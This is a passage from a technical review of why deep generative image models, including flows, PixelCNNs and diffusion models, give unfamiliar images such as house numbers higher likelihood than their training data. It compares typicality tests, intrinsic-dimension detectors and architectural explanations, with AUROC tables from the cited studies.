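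| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.832 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.540 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.414 |

The two-sided score corrects the worst failures but worsens the result for CelebA. A value below 0.5 means that a portrait's likelihood is usually closer to CIFAR-10's average than a CIFAR-10 picture's is. The portraits have slightly lower likelihoods on average, but CIFAR-10's likelihoods vary so widely in both directions that many of its pictures look more suspicious than the portraits.

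Wang and colleagues got 0.77 for the same pair with a PixelCNN++ and a similar score. Some of the difference may come from how each group cropped the portraits, since the one-sided AUROCs also differ (0.88 against 0.624).

A comparison by Serrà and colleagues makes the batch test look worse than it is. Their table of AUROCs, where 0.5 is guessing, lists the test at 0.420 for CIFAR-10 to SVHN and 0.140 for FashionMNIST to MNIST. Those figures match the shares of two-image batches that the test flags at a false-alarm rate of 1 or 2%, and flagging that many is far better than guessing.

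### Whether the old failures show a bad model

The threshold rule can fail because the model estimates density poorly or because density is the wrong quantity to threshold. Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by building another test from the same kind of model. They argue that if a model contains the information needed to recognise house numbers, its likelihood's failure to do so is not clear evidence of miscalibration.

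Their starting point is that the Gaussian shell test assumes a perfect conversion of images into independent noise, which is too much to ask of a network trained on limited data. They ask only for white noise, meaning values with equal variance and no correlation between them. An autoregressive model supplies such a sequence. Subtract its prediction from each pixel value and divide by the usual size of the error:

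$$R_t = \frac{x_t - \mathbb{E}[x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}]}{\text{standard deviation of the error at } t}$$

For familiar images these errors should be uncorrelated if the predictions are right. On unfamiliar images the model leaves some structure unexplained, such as the outline of a face, so neighbouring errors resemble each other. The test adds up the squared correlations between errors that are $l$ steps apart:

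$$Q = D \sum_{l} \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Wang and colleagues included only values of $l$ that compare a pixel with others in the same column, because other offsets mostly add noise. The calculation needs the model's average predictions but not its full density, so errors in the density should matter less. It also detects inputs that a shell test cannot. For example, a sequence that repeats the same two errors, whose squares sum to 2, has the same norm as a typical Gaussian sample. It therefore lies on the shell, even though its first two values determine all the rest.

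They compared this test with the two-sided likelihood score, and also ran it with a plain linear model in place of the deep network. The AUROCs for single images were:

| Data pair | Two-sided likelihood, deep model | White noise, deep model | White noise, linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
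| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet to SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models are "in some sense" calibrated on such outliers. The linear column supports a narrower conclusion, that simple correlations between pixels are enough to tell these data sets apart. A linear model does not represent animals or digits, yet it beats the deep network on five of the six pairs. When they removed that clue by testing CIFAR-10 against the CIFAR-100 classes that do not overlap with it, the white-noise test fell to 0.58 with the deep autoregressive model, though it reached 0.84 when applied to a VAE's reconstruction errors. A successful test on prediction errors also does not show that the density is correct.

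Generated images give more direct evidence of miscalibration. If a model matched its training distribution, its samples and fresh test images would have the same distribution of likelihoods. Kamkari and colleagues found that they often do not. A flow trained on MNIST gave real digits higher likelihood than clothing images in practically every comparison (AUROC 1.000), but it gave its own generated digits lower likelihood than the clothing images almost every time (AUROC 0.007). Their diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 could not separate CIFAR-10 test images from CIFAR-100 images by likelihood (AUROC 0.528), yet CIFAR-100 images had higher likelihood than the model's own samples in about 88% of comparisons.

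So real digits do not lie in this flow's typical set, and the batch test works only because it takes its reference value from real images. It checks whether new images have the same average likelihood as the training data. This is useful, but it does not show whether the model could have produced those images.

### What a match in likelihood cannot rule out

Any images whose likelihoods match those of the training data will pass the typicality test. A PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST images almost exactly the same likelihoods as clothing images, and testing in batches of 25 did not help. For a Glow trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than the average for new portraits was, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and keep the portraits. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that their test succeeds with large enough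 batches unless the unfamiliar data's typical set lies inside the model's, but they acknowledge that this exception occurs in practice.

Such matches are also easy to create. Lu and colleagues added faint noise to SVHN images, which moved their average likelihood from above CIFAR-10's to below it. Some lower noise level must therefore make the two averages equal, and even an enormous batch of SVHN images with that much noise would look typical.

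Serrà and colleagues point out that the images in a batch have to be of the same type. A camera or a website rarely supplies ten unfamiliar inputs of one kind in a row, and in a mixed batch, scores that are too high and too low can cancel out. By the 2018 Glow scores, twelve house numbers and one picture of random pixels average 3.42 bits per dimension, which falls between CIFAR-10's training images (3.386) and test images (3.464).

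A more basic objection is that probability theory does not single out one typical set. The Gaussian shell between distances of 53 and 57 contains nearly all samples, but so does the full ball of radius 57, which includes the origin. The ball holds slightly more probability and has only about one part in $10^{97}$ more volume. Nalisnick and colleagues mention in a footnote that the typical set is not the smallest set of high probability. Removing the neighbourhood of any particular CIFAR-10 picture from the shell would also barely change the shell's probability. Excluding the origin but keeping that picture therefore needs another justification, such as a guess about what unfamiliar images look like.

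Typicality depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does. In percentile coordinates the Gaussian becomes uniform, so the origin is exactly as typical as any sample.

### How far image densities really spread

The thin shell exists because a Gaussian's log-density is a sum of many independent terms, whose random variations mostly cancel. Photographs are not guaranteed to concentrate in this way, and Wang and colleagues knew of concentration results only for restricted classes of distribution, which do not cover general image data.

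*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) measured the spread by training a network to output $-\log p$ for an image with any amount of added noise. One part of the training objective trains the network's gradient with respect to the image to remove noise, as in a diffusion model. The other part trains its derivative with respect to the noise level to be correct, which ties together the values at different noise levels. At very high noise the distribution is almost a known Gaussian, which fixes the absolute scale. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 photographs gave nearly identical log-probabilities to the same images, so the values depend little on the particular training run.

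Across 50,000 grey 64-by-64 test images from ImageNet, density varied by a factor of up to about $10^{14{,}000}$. It was highest for images of small objects on blank backgrounds and lowest for images filled with dense texture. This range equals 11.4 bits per dimension, more than ten times the margin by which SVHN exceeds CIFAR-10.

Part of this range comes from using a continuous density. The plainest pictures have densities so high that they imply a negative number of bits, which is impossible for files with 256 grey levels. Cutting the range off at zero bits still leaves about 7 bits per dimension.

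The log-densities of the bulk of the data are also widely spread. Guth and colleagues fitted them with a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a long tail towards plain images. Its standard deviation is about 1.35 bits per dimension, compared with 0.016 for the log-densities of a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 and CelebA gave similarly skewed histograms, although the Gumbel curve fitted them less well. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) builds on this measurement and treats the broad spread as a property that artificial training images should imitate.

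This is evidence against the thin-shell picture. If CIFAR-10's likelihoods varied as little as a Gaussian's, a likelihood higher by one bit per dimension would distinguish every house number from the CIFAR-10 images, and the two-sided score would have an AUROC of 1 instead of 0.845. Real photographs have a wide range of densities, and an unfamiliar image's density can fall almost anywhere in that range without being unusual.

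The same measurement strongly supports the idea behind the typical set, that density says little about probability. Plain and textured pictures both turn up in a finite data set, so the vast differences in density must be almost exactly offset by differences in volume. Guth and colleagues illustrate this with classes of images, each spread evenly over its own region. If class $i$ makes up a fraction $f_i$ of the data and fills a volume $V_i$, then

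$$-\log p = \log V_i - \log f_i$$

With 3,072 dimensions, making a region 10% wider in every direction adds about 422 bits to the first term. Making the class a trillion times rarer adds, as before, only 40 bits. Density therefore depends far more on how much the images of a class vary than on how often the class occurs, and Guth and colleagues explain high likelihoods on OOD data this way. Their two networks still disagreed by about 0.1 decibels per dimension, a factor of $10^{41}$ for a whole image, so even a good density estimate cannot be used to tell whether a class is common, rare or absent. Guth and colleagues also warn that their training does not control the density away from the data, and that OOD detection using this density may be unreliable.

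### Thin regions around simple images

Kamkari and colleagues kept the principle that probability is density times volume and looked for a way to measure the volume around one image. They used the local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which the data can vary around a point. It is 2 on a sheet of paper and 1 on a thread, even though both sit in three-dimensional space.

Their example is a model made of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The familiar one is a flat disc, with width $\sigma$ in two directions and a tiny width $\varepsilon$ in the third. The unfamiliar one is a needle, with width $\sigma$ in one direction and $\varepsilon$ in the other two, and it has only a small share $\delta$ of the probability. The density at the centre of the needle is higher than at the centre of the disc whenever $\varepsilon$ is less than about $\sigma\delta$. With $\sigma = 1$,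 $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the needle is ten times as dense, but only one sample in a million comes from it. The volume around each centre is proportional to

$$\varepsilon^3 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{local intrinsic dimension}}$$

so every additional dimension multiplies it by $\sigma/\varepsilon$, here ten million.

For a general model they relate the dimension to the probability inside a small ball around an image $x$. When the radius grows from $r_0$ to $R$, that probability grows roughly as

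$$P(\text{radius } R) \approx P(\text{radius } r_0)\left(\frac{R}{r_0}\right)^{\mathrm{LID}(x)}$$

where $\mathrm{LID}(x)$ is the local intrinsic dimension. A high density gives the smallest ball a head start, but if the dimension is low, the probability grows slowly and the neighbourhood as a whole may contain very little.

The argument also explains why the reversal happens in only one direction. A model of CIFAR-10 can give house numbers a very high density while assigning them almost no probability, because they occupy a small region. The more varied pictures of CIFAR-10 occupy a large region, so a model of SVHN could not give them high density without also giving them a lot of probability, and it would then generate such pictures.

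### Estimating the dimension

In a flow, the estimate of intrinsic dimension comes from the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to images. Its singular values measure how far a small step in the noise space moves the image in each of $D$ perpendicular directions. A flow is invertible, so none of these values is exactly zero, and counting the nonzero ones would always give $D$. In practice many are tiny, so Kamkari and colleagues count only those above a cut-off $\tau$.

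Diffusion models need a different method. If we add a little noise to an image, the network's correction should point back to the surface on which the data lie, at right angles to it. Kamkari and colleagues collect these corrections for many noisy copies and count the independent directions among them, again ignoring singular values below $\tau$. Subtracting this count from $D$ gives the number of directions along the surface.

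To choose $\tau$, they estimate the average dimension of the training data from each image's nearest neighbours, then adjust $\tau$ until the model's own estimates match it on average. This calibration uses no unfamiliar images. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, it raised the detector's AUROC to 0.936, from 0.73 to 0.74 with two fixed cut-offs.

### The two-threshold detector

The detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its estimated dimension are both high enough. Low likelihood means rejection, as before. High likelihood with a low dimension also means rejection, because the image probably sits on a dense spike that holds little probability. These are the AUROCs with and without the dimension:

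| Data pair | Flow, likelihood | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

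The combined detector does much better on SVHN and MNIST and no worse in the easy direction, but the scoring method guarantees the second result. A detector with two thresholds has no single ROC curve, so Kamkari and colleagues tried 500,000 pairs of thresholds and kept the best detection rate at each false-alarm rate. Setting the dimension threshold to its minimum gives the plain likelihood detector, so the combined detector can hardly score lower than likelihood alone. Finding the best pairs also requires labelled unfamiliar images, which a real user does not have.

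Dimension alone does as well as the combination on CIFAR-10 to SVHN (0.936 for the flow) but fails on SVHN to CIFAR-10 (0.014). On each of these two pairs, then, the combination only matches the better single measure. Dimension is still informative, since replacing it with the steepness of the log-density under the same scoring gave only 0.722 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN.

The dimension estimates are less reliable than the detector's success suggests. Both methods recovered the right values over a range of cut-offs on artificial data with known dimensions between 50 and 200. But Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that on photographs the diffusion method gives very different numbers from established estimators. They think the detector still works because it only needs to rank images by dimension. Even if they are right, a ranking isn't enough to support an explanation based on actual volumes.

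Part of the difficulty may be that an image's dimension depends on the noise level at which it is measured. Guth and colleagues measured it by adding noise of variance $t$, denoising the image, and dividing the remaining squared error by $t$. Denoising easily removes noise that moves an image off the data surface but not noise along it, so the result counts the directions along the surface. For the same image, the count ranged from almost zero at high noise to the full 4,096 at very low noise. At intermediate noise levels, the dimensions of different images spanned nearly that whole range, and images with higher density had lower dimensions.

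That agrees with the link between density and dimension in the two-threshold detector, but these were all familiar photographs. A photograph of a plain object on a white background also has high density and low dimension, so the detector is liable to reject it along with the images of house numbers.

Geometry also doesn't explain where the spikes occur. A CIFAR-10 model could give high density to countless thin regions while assigning them almost no probability, and house numbers are only one of those regions. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that high density on house numbers might look like an "unbelievable coincidence". For flows, they cite Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the networks learn local correlations between pixels, which house numbers share with photographs of animals.

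## What the networks learn from pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the individual layers of trained flows to see how they learn local correlations. A flow learns to predict pixels well from nearby pixels, and it can do this about as well on images from other data sets. They believe the likelihood of unfamiliar images depends mainly on a model's inductive biases, the assumptions implicit in its architecture and training procedure, and much less on the training objective.

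### A coupling layer as a pixel predictor

RealNVP and Glow consist mainly of affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a part $x_{\text{id}}$ that it leaves alone and a masked part $x_{\text{change}}$ that it alters. A neural network reads $x_{\text{id}}$ and outputs a shift $t$ and a log-scale $s$ for every masked value:

$$y_{\text{id}} = x_{\text{id}}, \qquad y_{\text{change}} = \big(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\big)\odot e^{\,s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

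The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A shift does not stretch space, so the layer adds only its log-scales to the volume term:

$$\log\left|\det \frac{\partial y}{\partial x}\right| = \sum_i s(x_{\text{id}})_i$$

Training therefore pushes $s$ up. But a large $s$ also magnifies $x_{\text{change}} + t$, which moves the output away from the centre of the noise distribution and lowers the noise density. Both terms can be high only if $x_{\text{change}} + t$ is close to zero, so $-t$ must accurately predict the masked pixels.

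A single layer with Gaussian noise shows how much accuracy is worth. If $r$ is the prediction error for one masked value, that value contributes

$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^2 e^{2s} - \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

to the log-likelihood. For errors of typical size $\sigma$, the best choice is $e^s = 1/\sigma$, and the average contribution is then $-\log\sigma$ plus a constant. Halving the error adds one bit. By this rough measure, SVHN's lead of 1.075 bits per dimension in Glow means that the model's prediction errors on house numbers are about half as large as on CIFAR-10 pictures.

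The scale also varies from pixel to pixel. Kirichenko and colleagues found that $s$ was largest for background pixels and large patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black ones is nearly always black. The network makes many such confident, correct predictions on a smooth picture of any subject, unless faint noise disrupts them.

The usual masks make it easy to predict a hidden pixel from its neighbours. A checkerboard mask surrounds every hidden pixel with visible ones. The other common mask hides whole channels, but an earlier step has spread neighbouring pixels across different channels, so the network still receives the neighbours as input. A RealNVP with only two coupling layers, trained on FashionMNIST, could fill in the masked pixels of MNIST digits. In a larger RealNVP trained on ImageNet, the first layers predicted celebrity portraits as closely as ImageNet pictures.

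Flows also learn something about objects. Kirichenko and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CelebA portraits and used it to convert other images to noise. They replaced the noise values for a central square of 10×10 pixels with random ones, then converted the result back. The surroundings hardly changed, but a face appeared in the middle, even in house numbers and CIFAR-10 pictures. Even so, the flow gave house numbers higher likelihood than portraits.

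### Copying between layers

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP with horizontal masks on FashionMNIST to see what happens when a pixel's neighbours aren't visible. The first layer changes the bottom half of the image using the top half, the second changes the top using the bottom, and the third changes the bottom again.

The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly. The later layers predicted their halves almost perfectly, even for MNIST digits, although a network trained only on clothing cannot infer the top of a digit from its bottom. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to coupling-layer co-adaptation, in which the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer uses it to predict the top half.

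Copying an image does not depend on what the image shows, so it can also work on unfamiliar images, especially simple ones with little to encode. Kirichenko and colleagues expect the same process in flows with ordinary masks, but it is hard to separate there from prediction from neighbouring pixels.

### Other masks and narrower networks

If neighbour prediction and copying cause the reversal, blocking them should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared RealNVPs that each had eight coupling layers and differed only in their masks. Their new cycle mask divides the picture into quadrants and changes each one using the previous one, so information has to pass through four layers before it returns to its original quadrant.

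| Mask | FashionMNIST to MNIST | CelebA to SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Digits more likely | House numbers more likely |
| Horizontal | Digits more likely on average, but the ranking improves | House numbers more likely on average, but the ranking improves |
| Cycle | Clothing more likely on average | House numbers slightly more likely |

They also tried keeping the ordinary masks and narrowing the network that computes $s$ and $t$. Two extra layers compressed its internal signal to a few numbers and then expanded it, so the network could no longer reproduce its input pixel by pixel. On FashionMNIST, bottlenecks of 100, 50 and 10 units all gave clothing higher likelihood than digits, although the two distributions overlapped more with 100 units. As the bottleneck narrowed, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. With 10 units, the middle layers' predictions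 for a digit looked like pieces of clothing.

On CelebA, bottlenecks of 150, 80 and 30 units improved the ranking, but SVHN still received slightly higher likelihoods. Colour portraits are much harder to describe in a few dozen numbers than small grey images of clothing, so the success on FashionMNIST may not extend to photographs. It is still good evidence that the mechanism is real, because the change affected digits without making the model of clothing worse.

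### What the training objective leaves open

Two models can fit the training images equally well and still assign very different likelihoods to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove this for any bounded density $p$, any finite training set and any finite set of unfamiliar images. For every number $c$, there is another density $p'$ that equals $p$ on all the training images and is at least $c$ on all the unfamiliar ones.

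The proof moves probability around. Draw a ball around each training image, small enough that all the balls together hold at most half of the probability under $p$, and leave the density inside them unchanged. At least half of the probability lies outside. Move all of it into tiny balls around the unfamiliar images with a total volume of $1/(2c)$. The density there is then at least

$$\frac{1/2}{1/(2c)} = c$$

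This $p'$ is an absurd model that would fail on a test set, because it gives zero density to nearly every new photograph from the training distribution. The earlier example of a good CIFAR-10 model mixed with a tiny share of an SVHN model is more convincing, because its test likelihood is also practically unchanged. Both examples show that high likelihood on CIFAR-10 does not determine the likelihood of house numbers, so something besides the objective must determine it.

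Limited capacity does not explain why the flows give unfamiliar images high likelihood. When trained with the penalty on OOD images mentioned earlier, Kirichenko and colleagues' RealNVPs separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, CIFAR-10 from CelebA, and FashionMNIST from MNIST, whichever dataset in each pair was treated as in-distribution.

But the training did not generalize to a third data set. Flows trained to give low likelihood to either CelebA or SVHN still gave the other about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. A broader set of negative examples works better. Kirichenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich trained a PixelCNN to give low likelihood to 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge and varied collection. CIFAR-10 then received higher likelihood than all the other benchmark data sets.

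### How much of the likelihood is local

Visualizing a flow's layers shows that it uses neighbouring pixels, but not how much of the likelihood comes from them. Zhang and colleagues measured this with autoregressive models. The small network in their compressor predicts each pixel from only the 24 earlier pixels within three rows and three columns of it. Its samples have plausible textures but show nothing recognizable. Compared with a full PixelCNN trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, its negative log-likelihood was 0.13 bits per dimension higher on CIFAR-10, 0.02 higher on CelebA and no higher on SVHN.

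Everything a full PixelCNN learns about larger shapes therefore narrows SVHN's lead by only 0.13 bits, from 1.12 to 0.99, which is far too small a change to eliminate it. The same is true on FashionMNIST. When Zhang and colleagues widened the network's view from two pixels to five, the score for clothing improved from 2.93 to 2.88 bits per dimension and the score for digits worsened from 1.48 to 1.51, but digits still led by almost 1.4 bits.

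Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, found the same in Glow. They cut images into patches of 8×8 pixels and trained small Glows that treated the patches as independent. The summed likelihoods ranked images in nearly the same order as a full Glow, with a rank correlation above 0.95. They also computed a cruder score by taking the difference between each pixel and the mean of its 3×3 neighbourhood, estimating how common each difference was, and adding up the logs of those frequencies. This score had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's likelihood.

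In their most direct test of whether likelihood depends on texture or content, Schirrmeister and colleagues combined the Fourier amplitudes of one image with the Fourier phases of another. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase. The amplitudes determine how strongly pixels at each distance are correlated, and the phases determine where the edges fall. To a person, the mixture looks like the image that supplied the phases. But under a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the likelihoods of the mixtures had a rank correlation above 0.8 with those of the images that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with those of the images that supplied the phases.

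Information about objects is present in Glow but has little weight. Glow processes an image at three scales, and the last one holds 768 of the 3,072 noise values. When Schirrmeister and colleagues exchanged these values between two images, the depicted objects changed places too. The last scale's share of the log-likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.929, while the full log-likelihood scored 0.088. The two earlier scales vary far more from image to image, so they decide the total. (CIFAR-100, whose pictures resemble CIFAR-10 much more closely, remained difficult, at 0.600.)

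### Rankings across models

If local smoothness determines the likelihood, different models should rank the same images in a similar order. Lu and colleagues tested this on the CIFAR-10 test images, without using any unfamiliar data set.

The study included networks that were never meant to compute a density, such as I-JEPA, which learns to predict the features of hidden parts of an image. For these networks, the score combines a simple density over the features with the sum of the logs of the singular values of the network's derivative matrix, which replaces a flow's volume term. This score need not be a normalized density.

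Nearly all the models agreed to some extent. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet had a rank correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++ and 0.75 with iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. I-JEPA agreed less, at 0.46 with the diffusion model and 0.49 with iGPT. Lu and colleagues also compared the rankings with two measures of simplicity that involve no trained network:

| Model | Rank correlation with small JPEG size | Rank correlation with small differences between neighbouring pixels |
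|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diffusion model | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 |

DINOv2, another network that learns image features without labels, was an exception. Its correlations with the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT were all between -0.07 and -0.02, although it reached 0.42 with I-JEPA. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened because CIFAR-10 images had to be enlarged to the much higher resolution that DINOv2 expects. The diffusion model and I-JEPA also received enlarged images, so enlargement cannot be the whole reason. But on ImageNet photographs of eagles, DINOv2 correlated with both the diffusion model and I-JEPA (0.54 to 0.57), which makes a resolution mismatch plausible.

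Glow's ranking agrees almost perfectly with its volume term, but its rank correlation with the noise density is only 0.588. This fits the account that coupling layers give large scales to predictable pictures.

### Training on one complicated picture

Models may give simple images high likelihood because their training set contains simple images. To test this, Lu and colleagues retrained three models on the 10% of CIFAR-10 training images with the lowest likelihood, which are the most complicated. They also trained the models on only the least likely image, which was the same for all three. The table gives the rank correlation between each new model and the one trained on all of CIFAR-10. Paired figures come from two points in training.

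| Training data | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Least likely 10% | 0.80 and 0.94 | 0.91 and 0.98 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Least likely single image | 0.96 and 0.94 | 0.13 and 0.13 | 0.89 and 0.84 |

A Glow model trained on only one cluttered image ranks thousands of other images by likelihood in much the same order as a fully trained Glow. The likelihoods therefore cannot mainly reflect how common each kind of image was in training, and Lu and colleagues see this as a challenge to the usual interpretation of a fitted density.

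The result is easier to explain if the model learns to predict pixels from their neighbours. One picture contains 1,024 pixels, so it supplies about a thousand examples of how a pixel relates to those around it. Even a cluttered photograph has neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Any rule that predicts pixels this way makes smaller errors on smooth pictures than on busy ones, so it ranks them in roughly the same order whichever images it was learned from. The training images in this experiment included no simple pictures, but they had the local regularity that makes simple pictures predictable.

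Not every network learns such a general rule. After training on the single image, PixelCNN++ ranked other images by their resemblance to it, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to its colours and textures. Nobody has explained why iGPT, which is also autoregressive, did not do the same.

iGPT and PixelCNN++ start with no preference for simple images and acquire one in training, while Glow's architecture favours them even before training. One possible reason is that Glow's coupling layers normally change their input very little before training. The likelihood then depends mainly on how far the pixel values are from the centre of the noise distribution, which favours low-contrast images.

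### Dense flows

Two papers from 2019 instead attributed the problem to particular design choices. Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, argued that it mostly affects models with convolutional networks and coupling layers. They tested masked autoregressive flows (MAF) and block neural autoregressive flows (BNAF), which use dense networks with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, the MAFs reached an AUROC of 1.0, as did a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix.

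The Gaussian result is hard to believe, because Wang and colleagues fitted the same kind of Gaussian to the same data set and got 0.02. Just and Ghosal's average log-likelihoods were 5,060 for CIFAR-10 and about -199,300 for SVHN. This means that the squared distance from the mean, measured in the Gaussian's own units, is about 130 times as large for SVHN images as for CIFAR-10 images. Smooth images should not be that far out. The files of the two data sets store their pixels in different orders, so a mix-up could have applied the learned correlations to the wrong pixels and produced such a number. This is only a guess, but the conflict with Wang and colleagues' result makes the CIFAR-10 results weak evidence for dense flows.

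Their results for models trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST are more believable. The table gives their likelihoods in bits per dimension, assuming that they divided pixel values by 128, as their plots indicate. It also includes models from two other papers. Schirrmeister and colleagues' dense Glow replaces the convolutions with fully connected layers.

| Model | Source | Bits per dimension on clothing | AUROC, FashionMNIST to MNIST |
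|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, full covariance | Just and Ghosal | 6.5 | 0.87 |
| Small MAF | Just and Ghosal | 5.9 | 0.92 |
| Dense Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 4.8 | 0.81 |
| BNAF, rotated pixels | Just and Ghosal | 4.4 | 0.83 |
| Large MAF | Just and Ghosal | 3.8 | 0.74 |
| BNAF | Just and Ghosal | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| Convolutional Glow | Schirrmeister and colleagues | 2.9 | 0.15 |
| PixelCNN | Zhang and colleagues | 2.8 | 0.07 |

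Detection gets worse almost steadily as the models fit clothing better. The two BNAF rows, which use the same type of network, are the cleanest comparison. Just and Ghosal rotated the pixel space so that its axes followed the main directions of variation in the data, which preserves distances and volumes. After the rotation, the network modelled clothing worse and detected digits better.

Dense networks thus seem to reduce the effect largely by missing correlations between pixels, and a larger dense flow that captures more of them loses the advantage. (Just and Ghosal computed their AUROCs from a regression on the likelihood, which can flip a reversed ranking, so BNAF may have ranked the images slightly in reverse despite its AUROC of 0.50. Its average likelihood was a little higher for digits.) But a better fit does not always worsen detection. Kirichenko and colleagues' bottlenecks lowered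 the likelihood of digits without lowering that of clothing.

### Noise with several peaks

The prior of a flow is its noise distribution, and the prior of a VAE is the distribution of its random codes. Both are normally a single Gaussian. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) argues that this is a mistake for data that fall into separate clusters. A continuous invertible map cannot split one connected region into two, so some density remains between the clusters. In a two-dimensional example with two clusters, a flow with a single Gaussian prior gave points midway between them an average log-likelihood of -4.87, close to the real data's -3.25. With a two-peaked prior, the average for the midway points fell to -40.11.

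Kamoi and Kobayashi then trained a Glow on two FashionMNIST classes, trousers and sneakers, and assigned each class its own peak, with the peaks 100 units apart along one coordinate. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 nats, making the digits less likely than the clothing. That single coordinate could account for nearly all of the increase, because an image midway between the peaks is 50 units from each and loses $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 50^2 = 1{,}250$ nats of log-likelihood.

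A control experiment in the same paper counts against the bridge as the main cause. A Glow with an ordinary prior gave digits a negative log-likelihood of 1,595 when trained only on sneakers and 1,792 when trained only on trousers. With a single class there is no second cluster to bridge to, yet digits were still far more likely than under the two-peaked prior. The benefit may come from the labels instead. To send each class to its own peak, the network has to learn what distinguishes the classes, which ordinary likelihood training hardly requires.

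The method also did little for photographs. Even one CIFAR-10 class was too varied, so Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on one cluster of similar pictures from each of two classes. With Glow, the effect on SVHN was limited, although the prior's peaks were 400 units apart. An image midway between them would have lost 20,000 nats, so most SVHN images must have been near one of the peaks. Kamoi and Kobayashi acknowledge that the method is difficult to apply to complex data. PixelCNN has no such prior but still shows the reversal.

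### Architecture, training or pixels

The preference for simple images also appears in flows without coupling layers. Osada and colleagues tested two, iResNet and ResFlow, in which each layer adds a limited correction to the whole image, and simplified CIFAR-10 pictures still got higher likelihood. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the preference in rectified flows, which are closely related to flow matching.

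Convolutions are not necessary either, since iGPT is a transformer. Li and colleagues found similar behaviour in a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, which often accurately reconstructed noisy pictures of textures from a data set it had not been trained on.

The best evidence for why networks rely on neighbouring pixels comes from diffusion models. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares deep denoising networks with the best possible linear method, which has no convolutions or layers. The linear method relied on nearby pixels in much the same way. The paper shows that this follows from the correlations between pixels in the data set, and the pattern of reliance changed drastically on specialized image collections. It does not study the likelihood of unfamiliar images, but Wang and colleagues' Gaussian completes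 the argument, since it gives SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 without using a network.

The main cause is therefore in the pixels. Most of the bits in a photograph encode small local differences, and smooth pictures need fewer of these bits. The training objective adds up all the bits, and the local ones outnumber those that depend on what the picture shows, so the models learn to give smooth pictures higher likelihood. iGPT and PixelCNN++ do this only after training.

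Architecture affects how strong the preference becomes, as the bottlenecks and the untrained Glow show. Kirichenko and colleagues are right that some inductive bias has to determine what happens away from the training data. But the reversal needs only a weak bias, shared by very different networks, towards applying a rule learned on some images to others. To avoid the reversal, a network would have to learn that neighbouring pixels resemble each other in pictures of animals but not in pictures of house numbers, and no training image provides evidence for that exception.

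## The likelihood ratio against a background model

If most of a photograph's likelihood comes from local regularities that all kinds of photographs share, a reference model that has learned the same regularities can help subtract them. The log-likelihood ratio is the log-likelihood under the trained model minus the log-likelihood under the reference model. A low ratio suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

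### The best test between two distributions

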